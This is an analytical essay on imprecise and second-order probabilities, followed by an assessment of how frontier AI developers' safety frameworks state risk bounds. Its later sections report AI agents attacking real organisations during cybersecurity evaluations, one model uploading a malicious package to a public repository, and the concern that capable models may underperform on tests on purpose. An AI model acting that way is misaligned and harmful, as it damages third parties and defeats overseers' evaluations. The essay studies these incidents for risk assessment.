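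In Walley's theory, the expert may buy the ticket for anything below £1, sell it for anything above £10 and refuse to trade in between. Her *lower probability* of failure is then 1 in 10,000 and her *upper probability* is 1 in 1,000. Theories that use such pairs, or sets of probabilities, are called theories of *imprecise probability*.

*Lower Desirability Functions* (de Cooman, 1999) sets out two rules that the prices have to satisfy. First, no combination of prices may guarantee a loss. A ticket on failure and a ticket on success together pay exactly £10,000, so an expert who would pay more than that for the pair has made a mistake. Second, each price must take account of the others. Suppose she will pay up to £1 for a ticket on a stuck valve and up to £2 for one on a dead pump, and the two faults can't happen together. She has in effect agreed to pay up to £3 for a ticket that covers either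 fault. If she gives £2.50 as her highest price for that ticket, she won't necessarily lose money, but she has overlooked what her other prices imply.

The gap between the two prices typically narrows as she learns more. If she knows nothing, her interval runs from 0 to 1 and she accepts only bets she cannot lose. A single probability does not show how much she knows. In *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hosni (2012) quotes the economist David Schmeidler's complaint that two complementary events each get probability 1/2 if the evidence about them is symmetric, whether there is a lot of it or hardly any.

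On the betting reading, the interval describes what the expert is willing to do. It can't miss, because it isn't a claim that some unknown value lies inside it. An official who receives it therefore can't ask for its miss probability, and its width already reflects any caution the expert has. She may still misreport her prices or set them badly. If she sells tickets on many systems for £10 each and the systems fail more than once in 1,000 demands, she will lose money, which is evidence that she set the price too low. That test doesn't work for a one-off event, which has no frequency.

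### A correct value that the interval may exclude

The other reading assumes that one probability is correct but somebody is unsure what it is. De Cooman lists several situations in which this makes sense. The correct probability may be the one that governs a random process, such as the failure frequency of a program. It may be the expert's own probability, which an analyst only partly knows. Or the expert may be unsure of her own view, as people often are before thinking a question through.

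For the program, the interval is wrong if the software's failure rate falls outside it. A probability attached to that interval is therefore an ordinary probability about an unknown quantity, and the theoretical difficulties don't arise. In the other two cases, the interval is wrong only in the sense that it doesn't contain the figure the expert would settle on.

Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley defended the second situation in their 2004 paper "Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly". They hold that a single probability distribution is the right way to represent uncertainty. The imprecision comes from the interview, because an expert can give only a few rough judgements in the time available. The analyst can treat the expert's full distribution as an unknown and state how uncertain she is about it.

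This gives the miss probability a clear but limited meaning. An analyst could be 99% sure that an interval contains the expert's considered probability even if the expert is badly calibrated. A regulator usually wants to know how far to trust the expert, and better interviewing can only partly show that.

### The collapse and the regress

The American statistician Leonard Savage raised two objections to probabilities of probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He credited the first to Max Woodbury. If a person has a complete probability distribution f(p) over the possible values p of an event's probability, she can average them:

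P(event) = ∫ p f(p) dp

For a bet on failure on the next demand, only the average of the possible failure probabilities matters. Suppose an expert gives a 90% chance to a failure probability of 0.0005 and a 10% chance to 0.05. Her probability of failure on the next demand is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00545, and she should bet like someone who is certain that the failure probability is 0.00545. She could also have said she was 90% sure that the failure probability was between 0.0001 and 0.001. The average lies above that interval, and once she has the average, she doesn't need the interval to decide how to bet.

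Savage's argument is correct for a single bet. The spread matters again as soon as the plant needs the system more than once, or somebody tests it:

| | Expert certain of 0.00545 | Expert with two possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the next demand | 0.00545 | 0.00545 |
| The same, after 100 failure-free demands | 0.00545 | 0.00053 |
| At least one failure in 1,000 demands | 99.6% | 45% |

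The two experts agree about the next demand but disagree about almost everything else the plant's owner needs to know. The collapse argument is more serious for a one-off event, because there are no repeated demands. Even then, the spread affects how much the expert should revise the estimate when new evidence arrives.

Lassiter (2020) uses a problem about learning to defend precise distributions over probabilities against sets of probabilities with no weights. Under the usual rules for updating, a person who starts from total ignorance and keeps an unweighted set may never learn anything, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*. Her set includes some distributions concentrated so tightly near certain failure that a thousand successes barely change them, and others concentrated just as tightly near certain success. However long the tests go on, her interval for the probability of failure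 on the next demand still runs from about 0 to about 1. Weights would let her discount the distributions that predicted badly.

Savage also objected that the process has no natural end, because if an interval needs a probability, that probability seems to need one too. Suppose the expert is at least 90% sure of her interval but only 95% sure that this judgement is sound, and says nothing about what follows if it isn't. Her overall confidence in the interval could be as low as 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. If she is 99% sure of the 95%, it could be as low as 84.6%. Later levels matter less in this example because each new doubt is smaller than the last. If she were only 95% sure at every level, the lower bound on her confidence would shrink towards zero as levels were added.

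So an analyst can stop when another level would no longer change the decision, but nothing guarantees that she will reach that point. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, studied what happens as the levels continue indefinitely. They conjecture that if each level contains every possible distribution over the one below, almost all the distributions at the highest levels lead to the same answer, a uniform spread over the original set. Finite simulations support this conjecture, but the paper does not prove it. If they are right, the regress settles on an answer, but for a single event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1, that answer averages to 1/2, which is of little use as an estimate for a shutdown system.

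### When the second probability is only a bound

The collapse argument needs a complete second-order distribution. An expert who says only that she is at least 90% sure of her interval hasn't given one, so her statement doesn't determine a single average. In *Decision Making with Imprecise Second-Order Probabilities*, Utkin and Augustin (2003) represent this kind of statement by placing the probability that p lies between L and U between γ and some higher figure, which can be 1. Kozine and Utkin used a similar model, with bounds at both levels, for expert judgements of limited reliability.

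The expected risk then has a lowest and a highest possible value. It is lowest if p equals L whenever the interval holds and is zero whenever it doesn't. It is highest if p equals U whenever the interval holds and otherwise takes the largest value that anyone considers possible, C. Therefore

lowest expected risk = γ × L

highest expected risk = γ × U + (1 − γ) × C

For an interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, held with at least 90% probability and with nothing said about the rest, C is 1. The expected risk lies between

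0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009

and

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

The expert's interval spanned a factor of ten, and the interval for the expected risk spans a factor of more than a thousand. Nearly all the widening is at the top, since a 10% doubt can lower the bottom end only by a tenth. (With C at 1, the upper limit is the formula x + y − xy that engineers use for a one-sided bound on software.)

If the expert is also certain that the risk does not exceed 10%, the upper end falls to 0.0009 + 0.01, or about 0.011. The table gives the highest expected risk for other combinations.

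| Confidence in the interval | No limit outside it | Never above 10% | Never above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 0.101 | 0.0109 | 0.0019 |
| At least 99% | 0.0110 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| At least 99.9% | 0.0020 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |

Reducing the doubt about a bound from 10% to 1% helps about as much as showing that the risk can't exceed 10%. The 10% limit helps only if the expert is practically certain of it, as with the shutdown software.

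As with one-sided bounds, tightening the interval has almost no effect while the doubt is large. This is a weaker form of the collapse, because the interval and its 90% probability combine into a single wider interval, which the original upper end barely affects. De Cooman says that an analyst with no other information should use the combined interval for decisions.

A worked example in Utkin and Augustin's paper has an even starker result, though they don't comment on it. A decision-maker must choose between two actions, or a random mixture of them, whose payoffs depend on which of three states of the world is true. Two experts have given bounds on the probabilities of the states. The decision-maker thinks the first expert's judgements are right half the time and the second's at least 30% of the time. The mixture with the best guaranteed average payoff picks the first action with probability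 2/7 and the second with probability 5/7. The decision-maker has so little confidence in the experts that this mixture and its guaranteed average are the same as they would be for someone who had never heard of either expert.

Data can sometimes supply both the interval and the second-order probability, so that nobody has to guess the latter. *Robust estimation of risks from small samples* (Tindemans and Strbac, 2013) develops a method for rare failures of electricity grids. It leaves open how large an unseen failure could be, up to a stated maximum. Suppose 99 simulated days all pass without any loss of supply, and the analyst's initial ignorance counts as one extra observation. The average loss then lies between zero and 1% of the maximum. The method also gives a distribution for that upper limit, with a 5% chance that it exceeds about 3% of the maximum.

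### Does the expert really have one number?

O'Hagan and Oakley think that a single probability lies behind the expert's answers, while Walley allows that there may be only an interval. De Cooman showed that this disagreement has no practical effect for one important class of statements, in which an analyst gives a lower probability that an expert will find a given bet acceptable. He proved that these statements imply the same buying prices for the analyst whether she assumes that the expert has a single probability or only a coherent set of prices.

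For example, suppose an expert says only that he would buy the £10,000 ticket for £1. Then his probability, or the lower end of his interval if he has an interval instead, is at least 1 in 10,000. Either way, the analyst can be sure that he would pay 50p but not that he would pay £2.

If a second-order probability is also a betting rate, somebody must be able to settle the bet. The proof doesn't help with this more basic difficulty. Running a program many times can settle a bet on its failure frequency, at least roughly. A bet on what an expert would accept is harder to settle, because in de Cooman's model "acceptable" covers an infinite number of slightly different offers. He admits it may be impossible to check whether the event occurred and leaves this for further work. Anyone who strictly interprets probabilities as betting rates should therefore be wary of second-order probabilities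 about beliefs, even when they are only bounds.

### Intervals graded by confidence

Some theorists avoid the collapse by refusing to average. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1983), in *Decision making with unreliable probabilities*, represent beliefs by a class of probability distributions and add a measure of how reliable each distribution is. In a paper the year before, they imagined a woman invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and thinks they are equally good. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better but not which one. She gives each player a 1/2 probability of winning in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet at even odds only on the first.

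Under their decision rule, the decision-maker first discards every distribution whose reliability falls below a level she has chosen. She then finds each action's lowest expected value under the remaining distributions and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. A more cautious person sets a lower level, so she keeps more distributions and guards against worse possibilities.

In *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, Cattaneo objects that the reliability measure has no clear interpretation or mathematical form. If it is a probability, as in a later version by Sahlin, an analyst can use it to take an average, and the collapse argument applies again. If it isn't, a user can't tell what a reliability of 0.7 means or whether two experts use the scale the same way.

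Walley and de Cooman answered this by grading each possibility with an upper probability. The result is a series of nested intervals, each with a minimum confidence. Suppose an engineer is at least 90% sure that a failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, at least 99% sure that it is below 1 in 100, and at least 99.9% sure that it is below 1 in 10. The highest possible expected risk is an average over the nested bounds:

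0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.009 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0037

With only the first statement, the expected risk would have been 0.101. The two additional statements lower it by a factor of 27 without making the first bound tighter or more certain. An interviewer who wants a useful expected risk should therefore ask about several bounds, although experts have rarely, if ever, shown that they can judge the level of confidence the third statement requires.

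In 1992, Robert Nau gave graded confidence another betting interpretation, in which how much an expert will risk on a bound shows her confidence in it. She may bet at odds set by a narrow interval of probabilities when the stake is £10, but insist on a wider interval when it is £10,000.

In a 2013 theory by the economist Brian Hill, a person ranks nested sets of probabilities by her confidence in them, without giving that confidence a number. She has more confidence in the larger sets, and she uses a larger set when more is at stake. For example, a plant manager ordering spare parts might rely on an interval she holds with medium confidence, whereas a regulator licensing the plant would need one held with very high confidence and would plan for its upper end.

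In 2017 Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill applied this theory to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC uses two scales. One assigns ranges of probability to words, so that "likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%. The other grades confidence at five levels, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how well it agrees. Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, authors should not treat confidence as a probability.

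The IPCC's 2021 report uses both the likelihood and confidence scales for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. It puts the "very likely" range at 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper. A reader who sees only "very likely" would not know that the IPCC had more confidence in the lower end.

Bradley and his co-authors treat the probability word as a bound and the confidence level as the choice of a set of probability distributions. "Very likely, with medium confidence" means that every distribution in the medium-confidence set gives the claim a probability of at least 90%. The high-confidence set is larger and may include distributions that give it only 70%. The same finding could then be "likely" with high confidence, and a reader facing higher stakes would want to know that too.

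Experts find it easier to rank ranges than to give each one a number, because they can often say that they trust one range more than another even when they couldn't defend the difference between 99% and 99.9%. But a decision-maker can't put "medium confidence" into a calculation of expected risk, and an analyst can't add up the doubts about several components, as they could with numbers in probability bounds analysis. In Hill's theory, the decision-maker also has to decide how much confidence a given stake requires. That seems right, though two regulators may read the same report and choose different sets.

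### Rewarding an honest interval

An organiser who asks experts for intervals of probabilities needs a way to reward honest answers. The interval score can do this for the price of a house, because somebody eventually learns the price, but nobody learns the probability of a single event, only whether the event happened.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no ordinary scoring rule gives all forecasters good reason to report what they think, whether that is an interval or an exact probability. Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70% and another thinks it is exactly 60%. The first has good reason to report her interval only if it scores at least as well on average as "60%" at every probability from 50% to 70%, including 60%. The second prefers to report "60%" only if it scores strictly better on average than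 the interval when the chance is 60%, which contradicts the first condition.

If the organiser requires only that honesty never score worse than lying, the only rules that qualify give every report the same score. Someone who always answers "between 0% and 100%" then does as well as the best forecaster. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane had published a similar result in 2012. According to Singh and colleagues, it showed that a scoring rule must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let some more precise forecast beat an imprecise one. The second option encourages forecasters to claim more precision than they have.

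A forecaster with an interval can't rank her possible reports. One report may look better if the chance is 50% and another if it is 70%, and she has no weights to put on the two cases. Singh and colleagues bring in the decision-maker, who needs a rule for turning the interval into an action anyway. He tells the forecaster the rule and pays her a fixed fee plus a share of what he gains from the action.

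This isn't quite enough. Suppose she chooses a level of preparation between 0 and 1, and her loss is the squared difference between that level and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. Her best level equals the probability of rain. If she announces that she will use the midpoint of the interval, the forecaster can expect the same payment for reporting "50% to 70%", "59% to 61%" or "exactly 60%", so he has no financial reason to prefer the honest report. Singh and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every fixed rule that respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever the first has a lower expected loss under every probability in the set.

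Their solution is to choose the rule at random after the forecaster has reported. The decision-maker tells him beforehand only how likely each rule is. In the rain example, she might draw a weight between 0 and 1 and use it to average the two ends of his interval. If every weight is equally likely and his true interval is 50% to 70%, reporting "exactly 60%" increases his loss by an average of 1/300 of the largest possible loss. Only the true interval avoids such an increase, because a false one gives the wrong average for almost every weight. The proof also requires that each probability have its own best action, so it doesn't apply to an official whose only options are to approve or refuse.

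The forecaster must also judge his own prospects using the decision-maker's weights. Walley's theory permits a forecaster to refuse to assign weights to the ends of his interval. A forecaster who refuses has no reason to accept this requirement, and the impossibility result still holds for him.

For very small risks, the incentive to be honest almost disappears. If a forecaster's true interval runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and he reports its midpoint instead, the same scheme costs him about 7 parts in 100 million of the largest loss. A decision-maker could use larger payments or a different measure of loss, but she would still need thousands of comparable events before she could tell from the payments who had been honest. Even an honest answer would give her only the interval, and she would have to ask separately how confident he was in it.

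## Risk thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frameworks explaining how they judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. A company may define a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards, and then state that a model is below it. Or it may rate the risk that remains after safeguards, usually with a word such as "low". Both statements are bounds on risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and found none that defined acceptable risk as a probability of a given harm.

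### Thresholds without probabilities

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. One concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The most precise one concerns automated AI research, and a model can reach it by doubling the rate of AI progress. If computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, they would bring an 81-fold gain in a year at double the rate. These figures measure what models can do, not the probability of a catastrophe.

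Anthropic thinks developers who cross a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. It recommends this to the whole industry but says it can't commit to all its recommendations unilaterally. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but need not include the probability that this assessment is wrong.

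OpenAI uses two main levels, High and Critical. It defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell what probability of such harm the company would accept. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", which it links to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. It sets no criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models, meaning those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, because it considers its levels for them exploratory.

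The conclusions that companies draw from such thresholds differ in how anyone could show them to be wrong:

| Statement | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 can't fully automate entry-level AI research | Opus 4.6 does that work unaided |
| Google DeepMind: a model is below a critical capability level | The model displays the capability |
| OpenAI: it can't rule out that GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level for cyberattacks | Nothing that anyone learns later |
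| OpenAI: Astra is at the Critical level | Good evidence that Astra lacks the abilities in the definition |
| Anthropic: the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 is "very low" | Hardly anything short of a catastrophe |

None of these statements includes a miss probability.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI made the third statement on 7 August 2026, before it released Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. In August, OpenAI had said only that the probability of Critical ability was too high to ignore. It hadn't said what probability it would ignore, so the September designation doesn't show whether the August statement was right, and neither would a finding that Astra was far below Critical.

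The statement still had consequences. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

"Ruled out" is a much stronger claim. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. By August, models were scoring near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The tests could therefore hardly distinguish a model just below the threshold from one well above it.

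### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that a misaligned model will act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models that Anthropic had deployed by that summer. The company then rated one model after another:

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
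| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Models in the Risk Report | Low |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |

The words rank the levels of risk but don't show how far apart they are. The risk rose in April but was still rated "very low", so a reader can't tell whether it had doubled or grown by a tenth. The wording isn't always consistent either. In June, Anthropic wrote that the alignment risk from Mythos 5 "remains" low. A month later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the company said it had assessed Fable 5, the general-access model launched alongside Mythos 5, as posing very low risk.

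Anthropic moved its risk estimate to "low" in August, three weeks after the release of Opus 5. It cited "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The blogger thezvi reviewed the August report claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The report's argument leads to "very low" for the kinds of misalignment risk it covers, but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly advised engineers to usually claim one safety integrity level below the one they think most likely.

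This makes sense if the rating describes expected risk. Suppose "very low" means 1 in 100,000 a year, and the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument for that figure is wrong. With a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the expected risk is about 1 in 9,000. With a 5% chance, it is about 1 in 2,000, almost five times as high, though the most likely value is still 1 in 100,000. Anthropic may have reasoned this way, but readers can't check whether one step down was enough, because the rating comes with no figures for the size of the steps or the chance that the argument is wrong.

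The August report does contain a formula. It divides misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that affect a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The claims thezvi quotes fill in this formula with words. For example, broad unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. On EFSA's scale, "very unlikely" means 5–10%. If safeguards stopped half the harm, the expected damage would be 2.5–5% of what such misalignment could do unchecked. Anthropic presumably means much less than that, but a reader can't tell how much less from the words.

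### Whether the July incidents were misses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked three real organisations.

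Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still took offensive actions.

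None of these break-ins directly contradicted a published bound, because the bounds covered only the worst outcomes. Anthropic's ratings concern actions that make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A company could have many such break-ins without exceeding either. Nobody had published a bound on how often an agent would attack a system outside its test.

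Such a bound could have been tested. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these evaluations. If each was a separate run, and each of the three incidents happened in one of them, the rate was about 1 in 47,000. Suppose Anthropic had claimed beforehand that fewer than one run in a million would involve an attack on a real organisation. Even at a rate of exactly one in a million, the probability of three or more attacks would have been about 1 in 2,400, so the bound would almost certainly have been wrong. The incidents would not have ruled out a bound of 1 in 100,000, because at that rate three or more attacks would happen about 17% of the time.

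Anthropic itself came close to recording a miss, though, if the test is what a better-informed assessor would say. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk and cited the incidents as the reason. The company had also learned of an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, it then retroactively worsened its rating for the risk that a model helps someone make a known type of weapon. The earlier assessment had therefore turned out too favourable, whether or not anyone was harmed.

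The incidents also bear on Anthropic's claim that a model attempting serious harm would probably try several times and get caught at least once. thezvi objects that Anthropic did not notice the three attacks until events at OpenAI prompted a review. If monitoring had a 90% chance of catching each attack independently, it would miss all three about one time in 1,000, and if it had a 50% chance, one time in eight. The three misses are weaker evidence of poor monitoring than they seem, because one fault could have hidden them all, and Anthropic may watch its ordinary internal use more closely than it watched these tests. But Anthropic's argument requires an estimate of how often monitoring works, and the incidents are some of the few data anyone has on that.

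### Two chances of a miss

A model can be more dangerous than a bound implies because the tests missed an ability it has, which is a *false negative*. Even if the tests were right, the harm can exceed the stated level because people find a way to do damage with weaker abilities or because the safeguards fail. These two kinds of error have separate miss probabilities, and better testing reduces only the probability of a false negative.

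Suppose a developer states that a new model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has some dangerous ability. The test misses that ability in 10% of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. The model passes. By Bayes' rule,

P(ability, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

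Now suppose the developer is also 95% sure of the rest of the analysis, and that the risks in each case are as follows:

| After the model passes | Probability | Yearly risk | Contribution to expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests overlooked the ability | 2.4% | 1 in 100 | 0.000244 |
| Tests right, rest of the analysis wrong | 4.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000049 |
| Both right | 92.7% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |

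The bound is wrong in the first two cases, so its miss probability is about 7.3%. The expected risk is 3 in 10,000, three times the stated limit. The overlooked ability accounts for a third of the miss probability but four-fifths of the expected risk, because the harm in that case is much greater. All the inputs here are invented, but a developer who reports only that the model passed gives no real values for any of them.

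What a pass shows also depends on how likely the ability was before the test:

| Chance of the ability before testing | After a pass, if the test misses 10% | After a pass, if it misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 23% |
| 80% | 29% | 55% |

As models improve, developers should move down this table even if their tests stay equally good. Passing a test that was reassuring for a weak model may therefore be little reassurance about a strong one. This fits Anthropic's complaint that it is getting harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

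The tests may also become less reliable. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that very capable models will probably be able to underperform on purpose, so the false-negative rate may be highest for the models that matter most. A second test with the same 10% false-negative rate would lower the 2.4% to 0.25% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but it would hardly help if the model hid the ability from both.

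Developers can measure part of the false-negative rate by deliberately giving a model a hidden ability or flaw and counting how often testers miss it. Anthropic's policy includes something close to this, a plan to test its auditing methods with adversarial exercises. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in training, so the measured rate is better treated as a minimum.

### The critics' case

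In a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, Collman and colleagues examined five frameworks from 2023 to 2025. They asked what the chance was of failing to anticipate, detect or mitigate a dangerous ability, and found that the frameworks almost never addressed these questions.

The critics' main complaint was that companies confused what a model had shown in tests with what it could do. A test gives a lower limit on a model's abilities, since somebody may later get better results from the same model, but the critics said companies treated it as an upper limit. They quoted the frameworks and added the missing words in brackets. For example, they inserted "assessed as" where Google DeepMind described its process for models "reaching" a critical level.

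Collman and colleagues also objected to excluding risks on the grounds that nobody understands them, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did with highly persuasive models. They argued that estimating a risk to be below some percentage would justify leaving it out, but not understanding it would not. They wanted a number for every source of risk, including unknown ones, even if the number was a guess.

The versions they judged are out of date. Anthropic's current policy requires a rating of the remaining risk for each threat, which addresses part of their criticism. The August report discussed unknown misalignment at length but still rated the risk in words rather than numbers. The critics also believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superhuman AI at the current level of understanding, which helps explain why they suspect an honest estimate would stop development. But someone who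 thinks the risk is tiny has as much reason to want the estimate published.

Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks more systematically, scoring them on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51% overall, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, so companies can't fix that part by copying each other. No company had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them.

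A low score shows only that a framework lacks certain commitments, and a company may do more in private. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write one of the twelve frameworks. They took their criteria from a risk management scheme that members of SaferAI helped develop. They also judged the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the rewrite that introduced Risk Reports. But the central finding about acceptable risk doesn't depend on the scores, since readers can check for themselves whether the frameworks state a probability.

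### Why companies might do without numbers

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung gave the best-known defence of capability thresholds. They agree that a limit on risk is more principled. For example, a company could decide that its model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. But nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, whereas testers can at least observe what a model does. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds and then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds.

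A risk threshold that triggers a precaution can work well even when experts disagree about the risk. Suppose adding stronger safeguards means a loss of 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them means a loss of 1,000. The safeguards are worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.1%. If one expert puts that chance at 1% and another at 40%, they should still agree to add the safeguards. They don't need to settle on a number, or say how sure they are of it, as long as every serious estimate is on the same side of 0.1%.

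Leaving out a test's miss probability works much less well when the developer wants to keep the safeguards off. The developer then has to show that the chance the model is dangerous is below 0.1%. With a test that misses 10% of dangerous models, a pass is enough only if that chance was already below about 1% before the test. So a developer needs a miss probability to say that danger is "ruled out", unless an error would do little harm, but doesn't need one to say that it "cannot rule out" danger.

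Defenders can reply that a safety margin takes care of this. A developer can add safeguards when a model passes an easier test, well before it has the dangerous ability, so that a test that somewhat underestimates the model does no harm. The margin lowers the false-negative rate without anyone having to calculate it. This is a good reason to use margins, but somebody still has to decide how wide to make them. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company admitted that its methods couldn't give confident predictions for such a margin and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

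A company can also move the threshold. thezvi takes the frameworks seriously but no longer literally. He expects companies to redefine a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, to match the threat more closely. The revision may have been an improvement, but "not crossed" refers to a different bound after it than before, so nobody can combine the earlier and later results into one track record.

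### Numerical risk tiers

Schuett also co-wrote *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that gives numbers a larger role. It draws on a meeting at Oxford of experts from government, industry and universities. It proposes that developers sort models into tiers by the probability and severity of harm, with precautions fixed in advance for each tier. In its illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

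They think this suits cyberattacks best, because companies already report incidents and small harms will probably appear before large ones. If an estimate would be unacceptably uncertain, they would sort models by how much of a harmful scenario had already happened. If that is impossible too, they would use capabilities instead.

The trouble with this order of preference is that wider error bars raise the mean, as they did for reactor accidents. Take two models whose median estimates both give a 0.5% chance of serious harm. If the estimate for one could be too low by a factor of 3 (at the 95th percentile of a lognormal curve), its mean is about 0.6%. If the factor for the other is 10, its mean is about 1.3%. With a tier boundary at 1%, the second model belongs in the higher tier because of its uncertainty. A developer who drops the numbers when the error bars get wide would lose the information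 that put it there. It seems better to report the wide interval alongside the scenarios. (Whether experts can supply usable intervals for AI risks is a matter for evidence from elicitation.)

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more of developers on uncertainty than most frameworks do. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, but may give the estimate in numbers, words or both. They must also define measurable risk tiers, which they may base on capabilities, and leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

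The margin has to allow for limits and uncertainties in the assessment, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. The Code also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as something to consider. This is close to asking for a hit rate, but the Code doesn't require anyone to publish one, and "very low" with an adequate explanation could still satisfy it.

California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material". Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in a plainer sense that includes threats to human existence, and addresses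 the legal definition in separate documents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer words to numbers. If a developer puts the chance of some incident at 1 in 10,000 and it happens twice in a year, a prosecutor can cite that figure, but would find it far harder to prove "very low" false. Legislators who want companies to state how likely their risk bounds are to be wrong would probably have to protect honest estimates that turn out wrong, as well as require companies to provide estimates.

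## Confidence figures for AI safety arguments and risk models

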